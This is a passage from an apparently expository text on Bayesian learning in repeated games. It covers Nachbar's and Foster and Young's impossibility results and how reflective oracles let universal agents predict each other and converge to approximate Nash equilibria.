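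A better plan is for agent 1 to cooperate in round 4, defect in round 5, and then look at what agent 2 did in round 5. If agent 2 defected, it is following $g_5$, and agent 1 keeps defecting. If agent 2 cooperated, it is playing tit for tat, and agent 1 returns to cooperating after one round of punishment. This plan is worth 11 against $g_5$ and 19.28 against tit for tat, an average of 12.66. But no policy in the class defects unprovoked and later returns to cooperating.

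We could add this new policy to the class. Agent 2 would then have to consider it possible, which might change agent 2's best response. If that response is also new, agent 1 has to consider it, and agent 1's best response may change again. Nothing guarantees that the process ends in a class we can describe.

Starting from a natural restriction on beliefs doesn't obviously help. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) describes two agents that are each certain the other chooses its move every round by tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. In matching pennies, such an agent estimates the bias from past rounds and plays the side that does better against that estimate. Its moves therefore depend on the history rather than being independent tosses, so each agent is wrong about the other in the same way. Nachbar compares this to each player being sure that it is more sophisticated than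 the other. AIXI is in the same position when it faces another AIXI.

### Nachbar's four conditions

John Nachbar proved that the problem is general. His proof first appeared in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996), and *Beliefs in Repeated Games* strengthens it. For each agent, Nachbar considers the set of policies that the other agent thinks it might follow. He sets four conditions, though the later paper combines the second and third.

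- **Learnability.** Whenever both agents use policies from these sets, each one's forecasts of the other's next action become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If one set contains a deterministic policy, the other contains its simple translations, such as the policy of working out what it would do and doing the opposite.
- **Purity.** For every randomising policy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
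- **Consistency.** Each agent's set contains a best response to that agent's beliefs, or at least an $\varepsilon$-best response for every $\varepsilon>0$.

The second condition is meant to capture open-mindedness. A translation takes only a few extra lines of code, and Nachbar argues that an agent that can learn a policy but not such a trivial variant of it can hardly be called cautious. Any set defined by a standard limit on complexity, such as a maximum memory or number of internal states, satisfies both this condition and purity.

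In a large class of games, no beliefs meet all four conditions. In repeated matching pennies, some familiar sets fail as follows, even with the most favourable prior.

| Policies that each agent considers possible | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin in every round | Purity |
| Always heads, or always tails | Consistency |
| Toss a coin of fixed but unknown bias | Consistency |
| Any policy with a memory of at most $k$ rounds | Consistency |
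| Any policy at all | Learnability |

In matching pennies, let $s$ be any deterministic policy that agent 2 considers possible for agent 1. By caution and symmetry, agent 1 must consider it possible that agent 2 works out which side $s$ will show in each round and shows the other. Nachbar calls this opponent the evil twin of $s$. If agent 1 used $s$ against the evil twin, it would lose every round, and by learnability it would learn to predict each loss. Agent 1 would then keep showing a side that it is almost certain will lose, when tossing a coin would win half the time. So $s$ is not a best response to agent 1's beliefs.

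Nachbar requires a policy to be optimal after every history that the agent considers possible. This includes the long losing streak, even though agent 2 is probably not the evil twin.

No randomising policy in the set can be a best response either. Randomising is optimal only among equally good actions, so if a randomising policy is a best response, so is any deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions it might have taken. Purity guarantees that the set contains such a policy, but we have just seen that no deterministic policy in the set is a best response. Consistency therefore fails. The later paper extends this argument to approximate optimality. If a randomising policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, the deterministic one comes within $\varepsilon/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the minimum probability in the purity condition. For small enough $\varepsilon$,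 this leads to the same contradiction.

The evil twin is built like the diagonal program that defeats a computable predictor. Agent 1 would still learn to predict the evil twin, but it would no longer have a reason to stick to $s$.

Nachbar's theorem covers two groups of games. In the first, neither agent has an action that is at least as good as its other actions whatever the opponent does, and the conflict arises if the agents are sufficiently impatient. In the second, the most an agent can guarantee itself with a fixed action is less than the lowest reward the opponent can hold it to when the agent responds as well as possible, and the conflict arises however patient the agents are. In matching pennies, these two amounts are 0 and 1/2.

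In the prisoner's dilemma both numbers are 1, and defecting is always the better action in a single round, so neither part of the theorem applies. An impatient agent can satisfy consistency by always defecting, whatever it believes. This is partly why the grim-trigger example was possible, and it suggests that the example is a poor guide to other games.

Nachbar is careful about what follows. The theorem does not show that Bayesian agents will fail to predict each other, only that open-mindedness cannot guarantee success. Two agents that play a Nash equilibrium, each certain of the other's policy, satisfy learnability and consistency from the first round. But learning was supposed to explain how they got there. Nachbar concludes that if agents are both to optimise and to predict, a good deal of coordination has to be in place before the game begins. (The class of policies that agents can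 compute with a reflective oracle escapes the theorem because, as Wyeth and colleagues show, it violates purity.)

### Foster and Young's theorem

In matching pennies, the agents can predict each other accurately only if both randomise, but a rational agent randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that this equality is fragile. They make no assumptions about the agents' priors, and their argument doesn't require the agents to be Bayesian.

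Before the game starts, a small random amount is added to each agent's reward for each outcome. Each amount is drawn independently from a continuous distribution and stays fixed throughout the game. Both agents know the distribution, but each learns only its own rewards. In Foster and Young's illustration, the players bet snacks instead of money, so neither knows exactly how much the other enjoys an ice cream cone or a milk shake.

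Consider first an agent that cares only about the current round. Let agent 2's reward be $a$ if both coins show heads and $d$ if both show tails, both near 0. Let it be $b$ if only agent 2 shows heads and $c$ if only agent 1 does, both near 1. If agent 2 expects agent 1 to show heads with probability $p$, the two sides are worth the same to agent 2 only if

$$p=\frac{b-d}{(b-d)+(c-a)}.$$

With $b-d=1.03$ and $c-a=0.98$, for example, $p$ would have to be 1.03/2.01, or about 0.512. Agent 2's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and on the moves so far. It can't depend on agent 2's own rewards, which carry no information about agent 1. Only finitely many records of play are possible before any given round, so agent 2 can make only countably many forecasts. The right-hand side of the equation has a continuous distribution, so the probability that it equals one of these forecasts is zero.

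In every round, agent 2 therefore shows one side with probability 1, and by the same reasoning so does agent 1. If both predicted well, each would be nearly sure which side the other would show, and the one about to lose would switch. So at least one of them predicts badly in every round.

This argument is harder to make for patient agents. Agents that care about the future might follow predictable patterns of punishment and reward without randomising, and the condition for being indifferent between two long-term plans is no longer a simple equation in the rewards. Foster and Young assume that both agents learn to predict, and derive a contradiction. Under that assumption, there would be arbitrarily long stretches of play in which both agents very probably forecast well. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two agents' rewards add up to roughly zero. During such a stretch neither agent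 can expect much more than zero, because the other can secure about zero by tossing a coin. Neither agent can show one side with near certainty either, because the other would foresee it, collect almost 1 at once, and toss coins from then on.

Both agents would thus have to randomise in every round of the stretch, so each must be indifferent between showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, raising an agent's rewards for heads always makes the first plan better relative to the second. The two plans are therefore equally good for at most one value of those rewards, and nature has zero chance of drawing that value.

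The theorem holds for any discount factors below 1, provided the random amounts are small. With probability 1, at least one agent never learns to predict, meaning its average squared forecasting error does not go to zero, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result extends beyond matching pennies to every two-agent zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action positive probability. If the random amounts are normally distributed, and so can be large, prediction fails with positive probability in any finite game, because adding them may turn the game into something close to matching pennies.

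An outside observer might notice nothing wrong. Foster and Young mention fictitious play, in which each agent treats the other's past frequencies as a forecast and responds to them optimally. In matching pennies the long-run frequencies of heads and tails under this rule approach one half each, just as in equilibrium. Yet neither agent is tossing a fair coin, and neither is learning what the other will do next. (Wyeth and colleagues explain that the reflective-oracle agents avoid this theorem too, because their rewards can't be arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.)

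### What economists have given up to get learning back

One response is to require less of the forecasts. Foster and Young consider agents whose forecasts correctly average over all the rewards that the opponent might have. These averages converge to equilibrium play, but they remain wrong about almost every particular opponent. The economist Yaw Nyarko treats the averages as what matters. His paper *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that when agents have private information, we should look for an equilibrium among their beliefs, and that under a suitable condition Nachbar's conflict between optimising and predicting then disappears. An agent in such an equilibrium knows how opponents of a certain kind behave, but may never be able to predict the one it faces.

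Another option is to relax rationality slightly. Foster and Young's proof depends on agents that abandon an action as soon as it is worse by any amount. Norman describes a 2015 result by Yuichi Noguchi in which agents choose nearly optimal actions, with probabilities that change smoothly as the values of the actions change, so two actions of almost equal value both have a real chance of being chosen. Noguchi constructs priors for such agents that lead to approximate equilibrium in any finite game with slightly perturbed rewards, including matching pennies. But the priors are carefully designed for this purpose, and the result also needs a condition on the complexity of the agents' policies.

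Foster and Young later gave up Bayes' rule as well. The agents in their *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) each hold a single hypothesis about the opponent's policy, play an $\varepsilon$-best response to it, and test it frequently against recent play. When a hypothesis fails, the agent adopts a new one. Unlike a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth, such an agent can recover from wrong initial beliefs.

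Norman keeps Bayes' rule and questions learnability instead. Nachbar requires each agent to be able to learn every policy in the opponent's set, including policies that no sensible opponent would use. In one example game, both agents get nothing if their coins match, 2 each if agent 1 shows heads and agent 2 tails, and 1 each if agent 1 shows tails and agent 2 heads. If agent 1 always shows heads, its evil twin is an opponent that also always shows heads. This keeps agent 1's reward at zero, but the twin gets zero too. Two agents that optimise and learn to predict each other will never keep playing this way, so neither needs a prior that could learn it. In matching pennies, by contrast, the evil twin wins every round, so a rational agent would willingly use its policy.

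Norman therefore requires only that agents learn to predict the play that their own near-optimal policies produce. Together with consistency, this is enough for play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, under a weaker measure of closeness that gives little weight to the distant future. In one example, two agents do best by choosing the same action, and each has a uniform prior over all policies that remember up to a fixed number of rounds. If that number is large enough, these policies include near-optimal ones that randomise until the agents happen to coordinate, then repeat the same actions from then on. Both agents must know the limit on memory, because otherwise an opponent's policy could keep surprising them.

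A second example, which Norman takes from the economist Alvaro Sandroni, is more relevant to cooperation. In games where one outcome is best for both agents, such as the coin game that pays 2 each, patient agents who start out believing that the other will reciprocate find it optimal to cooperate in every round, and each grows confident that the other will too. But the agents must believe in reciprocity from the beginning, and the theory of Bayesian learning does not require them to.

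Neither example carries over to matching pennies. Norman proves that in this game even the weaker form of learnability conflicts with caution, symmetry and purity, at least for impatient agents.

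## What is a reflective oracle, and how can it answer questions about itself?

A diagonal program defeats a predictor by reading the prediction about itself and then doing something else. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues described a hypothetical device, the reflective oracle, whose answers stay correct even about such programs because it gives some answers at random. A program can query the oracle about the output of any program, including programs that query the oracle themselves. Two agents that share a reflective oracle can therefore predict each other without simulating each other.

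### Queries and answers

We start with ordinary programs and add two instructions, one that tosses a coin with any rational bias and one that sends a query to the oracle. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a rational threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. We assume for now that $T$ always halts and outputs either 0 or 1. The question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and the oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.

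An oracle is just a table that lists, for every query, the probability $O(T,x,p)$ of a yes. If a program repeats a query, it gets independent answers with the same probability. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when its own queries go to this oracle. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p,\\ 0 & \text{if } \lambda_T^O(1\mid x)<p.\end{cases}$$

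If the output probability is exactly $p$, then $O(T,x,p)$ may be any number from 0 to 1. The definition specifies which tables are acceptable but not how to produce one.

A program can estimate any program's output probabilities with a few oracle queries, without running that program. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers no at the threshold 1/2, yes at 1/4, no at 3/8, no at 5/16 and yes at 9/32. These five answers place the probability between 9/32 and 5/16, and each further query halves the interval.

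### The program that does the opposite

Now let $T$ be a program that queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Kleene's theorem, which lets two agents have each other's source code, also lets a program refer to its own.

Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, so that $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ is above 1/2, then $T$ outputs 1 less than half the time, so a reflective oracle would always have to answer no, and $r$ would have to be 0. If $r$ is below 1/2, then $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, and $r$ would have to be 1. The only value left is $r=1/2$, where $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may give either answer. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by tossing a fair coin.

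The oracle's probability of answering yes depends on the threshold. If $T$ asks about a threshold of 0.7 and again does the opposite of the answer, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.3, so that $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Repeating the query doesn't let $T$ contradict the oracle either. If $T$ asks 1,001 times whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of the majority answer, the only consistent response is still a fair coin flip. To contradict the oracle, $T$ would have to establish that its output probability is exactly 1/2, which no finite number of queries can do.

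A program that outputs whichever bit the oracle says is likelier has the reverse problem, because several answers are consistent. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also consistent, and so is choosing between 0 and 1 with a fair coin. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about this program, each correct for the program when it uses that oracle.

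### Programs that never halt

If a program can stall, its probabilities of 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. Leike and colleagues use a definition that covers this case:

$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0.$$

For a program that always halts, these conditions are the same as before. But suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must then answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. For thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, it may give any answers, including random ones.

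Wyeth and colleagues add a stricter requirement that there be a single cutoff in this range. The oracle answers yes below the cutoff, no above it, and randomly only at the cutoff itself. If the cutoff is 0.4, the oracle treats the program as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which splits the missing 0.2 equally. A program can find the cutoff by the same halving method as before. The oracle thus completes a semimeasure, turning it into a full probability distribution.

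Solomonoff's mixture has to include programs that run forever without producing their next output, but with a reflective oracle every program gives proper probabilities. A program with access to the oracle can then compute the mixture of all these programs, which lets universal agents include each other among their hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues object that the oracle divides the missing probability arbitrarily, without regard to how simple the programs are, and so distorts a mixture that is supposed to favour simplicity. Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, leaves the missing probability out. They also see an advantage in the reflective oracle, because it can serve agents with different priors at the same time.

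### Why a reflective oracle exists

Suppose a program makes a limited number of queries, all of them the same query about itself with threshold $p$. Let $f(r)$ be the probability that the program outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes with probability $r$. Summing over every possible series of answers shows that $f$ is a polynomial in $r$, and therefore continuous. If $f(0)\le p$, always answering no is consistent, and if $f(1)\ge p$, always answering yes is consistent. Otherwise $f(0)>p>f(1)$, so $f(r)=p$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1, and answering yes with that probability is consistent.

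A complete oracle has to satisfy infinitely many conditions like this at once, and they depend on one another because programs can query the oracle about other programs. Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that an oracle can satisfy them all. John Nash used the same theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

Start with a guess at two infinite tables, one with the probability of a yes for every query and one with the probability that each program outputs 1, where "program" includes a program stopped partway through its run. Then revise both tables using the guess:

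- For a query, the new entry is 1 if the guessed output probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
- For a program that has just halted, the new entry is its output, 0 or 1.
- For any other program, look one step ahead. The new entry is the guessed value of the next state, or a weighted average of two such values if the next step is a coin toss or a query.

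If a pair of tables is one of its own acceptable revisions, its table of answers is a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the acceptable revisions of any guess to form a convex set, meaning that any average of two acceptable revisions is also acceptable. The revisions meet this requirement only because the oracle may randomise at equality. If it had to choose 0 or 1 there, the self-defeating program would have no consistent answer.

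The rules also let the oracle treat stalled programs arbitrarily. A program in an endless loop never reaches a halting state, so the rules require only that each of its states has the same value as the next, and any shared value satisfies this.

### Why some reflective oracles are limit-computable

Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to find the tables, and Wyeth and colleagues recall that the original proof seemed to put the oracle beyond every standard level of computability. But Leike and colleagues found a search that converges to a reflective oracle.

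The search goes through all queries in a fixed order. At stage $k$ it has provisional answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the program named in each of these queries for $k$ steps, using the provisional answers. If a program runs out of time or makes a query that is not yet on the list, the search counts it as giving no output. The search also subtracts a small allowance for rounding from the output probabilities, so they can be too low but not too high. If one is still high enough to contradict a provisional answer, the search rejects that set of answers and tries another, going back to an earlier stage when no alternatives are left.

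This works because each condition in the definition applies only when an output probability exceeds some bound. If it does, a long enough run will confirm this, so the search detects every mistake in finite time. We already know that a reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers pass every test, so the search never runs out of options. Each stage has only finitely many sets of answers to try, so the search changes its choice at each stage only finitely often. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit-computable.

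Limit-computability is the best we can hope for, because no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute the oracle's answer about the program's own output, instead of sending a query, and then output the opposite. Such a program contains no coin tosses, so the oracle must answer with a definite yes or no, and an estimate of $O$ to within 1/3 is enough to tell which. The program's output would then contradict the oracle's answer.

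Leike and colleagues prove that no method of deciding whether programs halt works with every reflective oracle. For example, we could ask the oracle, with a threshold of 1/2, about a program that runs another program to the end and then outputs 1. If the other program halts, the oracle must answer yes. If it never halts, the oracle may answer either yes or no, so a yes doesn't tell us whether the other program halts.

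### Two agents that query the same oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the oracle to games that last one round. Let each agent choose between action 1 and action 0, with rewards between 0 and 1. For agent 1 we write a comparison program $E_1$, which works out agent 1's reward for each action, given what agent 2's program does, and then outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+u_1(1)-u_1(0)\big),$$

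where $u_1(a)$ is agent 1's expected reward for action $a$. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Agent 1's whole program is a single query that asks whether $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. Agent 2 does the same with its own comparison program $E_2$.

The programs refer to each other in a circle, since $E_1$ runs agent 2's program, which queries the oracle about $E_2$, which contains agent 1's program. This doesn't lead to an endless regress of simulations, because querying the oracle about a program doesn't involve running it. When $E_1$ runs agent 2's program, that program makes one query and halts.

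In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and suppose agent 1 shows heads with probability $s$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, so it wins with probability $q$ by showing heads and $1-q$ by showing tails. The formula gives $q$, so agent 1 in effect asks whether agent 2 shows heads more than half the time. By the same calculation, agent 2 asks whether agent 1 shows tails more than half the time.

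If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make agent 1 show heads every time. They would then make agent 2 show tails every time, so $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the same steps would make $q$ equal to 1. So $q$ must be 1/2, and similar reasoning shows that $s$ is 1/2 too. Each agent shows heads with probability 1/2, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

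In general, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective condition for their comparison programs. For every Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with rational rewards, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The proof covers any number of agents, and an agent with more than two actions can compare its actions two at a time.

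Unlike classical game theory, the result doesn't require the players to be specified in advance. An agent's model of the world is one large program, and other agents may be parts of it like anything else. But the theorem doesn't explain how two strangers would come to play an equilibrium, because it assumes that the agents already know the game and each other's programs, and that the oracle's answers are consistent from the start.

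Equilibrium play can also be bad for both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns one point less than defecting whatever the other agent does, which is a difference of 1/3 when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. If action 1 is to cooperate, each comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so every reflective oracle answers no and both agents defect. Philosophers call this way of comparing actions, which changes one agent's action while holding the other agent's program fixed, causal decision theory.

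Conversely, we can find an oracle's answers by solving a game. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of queries about programs that each make at most $B$ oracle calls, all to queries in the same set. They assign each query a player, who chooses yes or no. The player's payoff for choosing no is $p$, and the payoff for choosing yes is the probability that the program outputs 1, so in equilibrium the player answers as a reflective oracle would.

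A program may make the same query several times and needs independent answers, so extra players imitate the original one. Each imitator plays a variant of matching pennies against a further player, with rewards chosen so that in equilibrium the imitator randomises exactly as the original does. With $n$ queries the game has $n(2B+1)$ players, so the self-defeating program, with one query and one call, needs three. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers for a set of queries like this.

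### More than two symbols

So far all outputs have been single bits. We can encode larger sets of actions and percepts as strings of bits, but this makes proofs awkward. An oracle that handles longer outputs directly is no more powerful, according to the post *Multibit reflective oracles*, because we can build one from a single-bit oracle. But a multibit oracle makes simplicity priors easier to define.

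Wyeth and colleagues define an oracle for any finite set of symbols. Each query also names a symbol, and for every program and input there is one cutoff per symbol. Each cutoff must be at least the probability that the program outputs its symbol, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Suppose a program outputs each of three symbols with probability 0.2 and stalls with probability 0.4. Without the condition on the sum, the oracle could add the missing 0.4 to all three symbols, giving each a probability of 0.6, for a total of 1.8. Wyeth and colleagues extend the existence proof and the search procedure to these oracles, so some of them are limit-computable too.

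They also describe a typed oracle for programs that produce different kinds of output. Two players may have different sets of actions, for example, or one program may choose actions while another produces percepts. The typed oracle completes each program's probabilities within the right set of symbols, and treats an output of the wrong kind as if the program had stalled. A separate oracle for each type would not be enough, because the oracles would have to answer queries about each other. With a single typed oracle, a program can represent a game together with the other players, and an agent that doesn't know the game can include that program among its hypotheses.

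### Do agents have to share an oracle?

The results about several agents assume that the agents all use the same reflective oracle, but there are many. Wyeth and colleagues show that these oracles can differ widely. If a program stalls on every input, an oracle can complete it in any way. So for any infinite sequence of symbols, however uncomputable, some reflective oracle makes this program appear to produce it. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit-computable, although others are.

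In the version of matching pennies where both agents win if the coins match, always heads, always tails and fair coins are all equilibria, and each corresponds to some reflective oracle. If agent 1's oracle selects heads and agent 2's selects tails, both agents lose, although each oracle is right about every program that uses it. Agent 1's oracle describes what agent 2's program would do with agent 1's oracle, but agent 2 uses a different one. Playing repeatedly may not solve the problem, because there may be no program that uses agent 1's oracle and behaves like agent 2. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary matching pennies, because every reflective oracle has both agents toss fair coins.

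Agents that share an oracle have in effect agreed on an equilibrium for every game before they play any. A more realistic theory would have to explain how they reach that agreement, perhaps by negotiating. Some later proposals design the oracle to favour cooperative equilibria, but the agents must still share it. Real agents would also have to replace the oracle with a computable approximation, and there is no reason to expect them all to choose the same one.

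The difficulty would shrink if there were a natural family of oracles in which an agent with one oracle could at least approximate the behaviour of an agent with another, but it isn't clear that such a family exists. Wyeth and colleagues prove that programs with access to any reflective oracle can reproduce every computable probability distribution, and leave open whether all reflective oracles have anything more in common.

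Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and concede that it is hard to justify. They are most confident in it for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, since one agent can reasonably use the same oracle for both. In that case, they expect the convergence results to hold even if the environment doesn't use an oracle, as long as the environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. They also point out that people reasoning about each other's reasoning have to stop somewhere, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of how they stop.

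### Is the oracle useful outside games, and could a real agent approximate it?

Predicting an equally powerful agent is a special case of dealing with an environment more complex than oneself, so we would expect a good theory of the general ability to cover games. Yet it is hard to name a physically realistic environment without other agents in which a reflective oracle would help. If there are hardly any, then either the oracle is a poor model of how agents deal with complexity, or agents need a special design for games. The second possibility implies that an AI without this design could outperform people at almost everything, including science and engineering, and still fail badly at games, which is conceivable but seems unlikely.

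Self-prediction is a partial reply. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to give an agent consistent beliefs about its own future actions, which doesn't require any other agents. But the agent is still predicting a reasoner that uses the oracle, and this doesn't show that the oracle helps with other kinds of complex environments.

Reflective oracles are also uncomputable, while a real agent has tight limits on time and memory. This is probably the least serious of the objections here, because versions with limited computation seem possible. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A randomised program can therefore approximate the agent. They still regard unlimited computation as its main weakness, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility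 of improving itself.

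## Do universal agents with a reflective oracle reach equilibrium in a game they know?

Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem requires each agent's beliefs to give some weight to the policies the others actually use. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a large class of policies for which this holds. They prove that Bayesian agents with beliefs over this class come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game with computable rewards. The agents must know their own rewards, see each other's actions and share the oracle.

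### The class of policies

All the agents use the same fixed reflective oracle. A policy belongs to the class if some program that can toss coins and query the oracle chooses actions with exactly the policy's probabilities.

We could equally ask for a program that estimates the action probabilities. If a program draws actions, another program can use the oracle to estimate their probabilities by the halving method. To go the other way, a program can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per action, with the estimated probabilities as lengths. It then generates a random number bit by bit until the bits place the number inside one segment, and takes that segment's action.

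The class contains every computable policy, whichever reflective oracle we choose. With the oracle, a program can list the whole class by going through all oracle programs $T_1,T_2,\dots$ and using the oracle to complete each one's probabilities. Every entry is a proper policy, because completed probabilities add up to 1. No policy in the class is missing, because completion doesn't change probabilities that already add up to 1. Without the oracle, no program can list exactly the computable policies, because it can't determine which programs stall.

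### Best responses within the class

Suppose first that an agent knows the game and the other agents' programs. The probability of its next percept is then a ratio of two finite sums over everything the agent cannot see. Each term is a product of probabilities that a program can estimate, so a program can estimate the agent's whole personal environment.

The program can also estimate the value of each action by looking a fixed number of steps ahead and working backwards to find the best plan over those steps. Rewards beyond that point can add only a limited amount, which shrinks toward zero as the program looks further ahead.

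Even good estimates can't reveal an exact tie, so they are not enough to choose an action. Wyeth and colleagues let the oracle choose, using the comparison program from one-round games but replacing one-round rewards with long-term values. If two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer is optimal. The resulting policy is therefore exactly optimal, and it belongs to the class. Leike notes that a deterministic optimal policy also always exists, but that programs with the oracle typically can't compute it.

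All the agents can respond optimally to one another at the same time. Kleene's theorem lets us write one program per agent, each containing the code of all the programs. Each program uses this code to work out its agent's personal environment, then constructs a best response and follows it. It predicts the other agents by querying the oracle about their programs instead of running them, so every program halts. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium in any computable game. Each policy also remains a best response after histories that never occur, a property called subgame perfection.

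These agents have nothing to learn, since they know each other's programs from the start.

### A policy that dominates all the others

An agent that doesn't know its opponent's policy needs a belief about that policy, and the belief can itself be expressed as a policy. If the policy expressing the belief belongs to the class, a program can estimate the environment the agent expects, so the class contains a best response to it. If it also dominates every policy in the class, the belief contains a grain of truth about any opponent from the class. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy with both properties and call it $\zeta$ (zeta).

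The obvious candidate is a weighted average of the policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ in the list, with weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$. This works if the weights add up to 1 and a program can estimate them. But simplicity weights such as $2^{-K}$ add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. As with Solomonoff's mixture, the probability of the next action is then a ratio whose estimates can fall as well as rise. The method for drawing actions allows segments to grow but not to shrink.

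Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the denominator. For any policy $\pi$ and history $h$, let $\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ assigns to the agent's actions in $h$, each given the steps before it. Their program $Q$ does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code, which Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It queries the oracle about $Q$'s completed probabilities for the actions already in $h$, and multiplies them to get $\zeta(h)$.
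3. For each possible next action $a$, it approximates the following sum from below, adding more policies as it goes:

$$\lambda_Q(a\mid h)=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\pi_k(h)}{\zeta(h)}\,\pi_k(a\mid h).$$

4. It draws an action with these probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it may run forever without choosing one.

The oracle completes $Q$'s probabilities, and the completed policy is $\zeta$. The definition refers to $\zeta$ but isn't circular, because $\zeta(h)$ involves only earlier actions. To choose its tenth action, for example, $Q$ needs its completed probabilities for the first nine, which it gets from the oracle by the halving method, without simulating itself. $Q$ can estimate $\zeta(h)$ from above and below, so it can make its estimates of the whole sum rise steadily.

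Suppose the list contained only two policies for showing a coin, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and "toss a fair coin" with weight 1/4. The weights sum to 3/4, leaving 1/4 missing. If the oracle splits any missing probability equally, the first two actions work out as follows.

| | Heads | Tails | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action, from $Q$ | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| First action, completed | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
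| Second action after heads, from $Q$ | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Second action after heads, completed | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the third row, $Q$ divides by 3/4, the completed probability of heads in the second row. The original weighted average gives two heads in a row a probability of $1/2+1/16=9/16$. The completed policy gives them a slightly higher probability, $3/4\times5/6=5/8$.

The completed policy never gives less than the weighted average, because completion can only add probability. Writing $ha$ for the history $h$ followed by action $a$,

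$$\zeta(ha)=\zeta(h)\,\zeta(a\mid h)\;\ge\;\zeta(h)\,\lambda_Q(a\mid h)=\sum_k w_k\,\pi_k(ha)\;\ge\;w_k\,\pi_k(ha)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

So $\zeta$ dominates every policy in the class, with the policy's weight as the constant. The same inequality guarantees that $Q$'s probabilities never add up to more than 1. The argument works however the oracle distributes the missing probability, and $\zeta$ need not be an exact weighted average of the policies.

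### From dominance to equilibrium

Suppose the agents play an infinitely repeated game with computable rewards. Each agent knows its own rewards and sees all actions. It believes that every opponent independently follows $\zeta$, and it plays the best response described above, with the oracle breaking ties. Because that best response is in the class, $\zeta$ dominates it, so every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others.

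Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. For every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1, there is a round after which play is always $\varepsilon$-like that of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents don't need to know each other's rewards. They also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, because $\zeta$ covers every opponent in the class. They can use different weights, since the inequality holds for any positive weights that a program can approximate from below.

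Kalai and Lehrer's conditions would also hold if we gave the agents correct beliefs about an equilibrium from the start. The advantage of $\zeta$ is that the agents begin without knowing which policy in a very wide class they face.

### Repeated matching pennies

In matching pennies, this theorem implies that both agents end up randomising, showing heads about half the time. They do this even though a Bayesian agent never gains by randomising. Wyeth and colleagues discuss the case where $\gamma$ is close to 0, so the agents care mainly about the current round.

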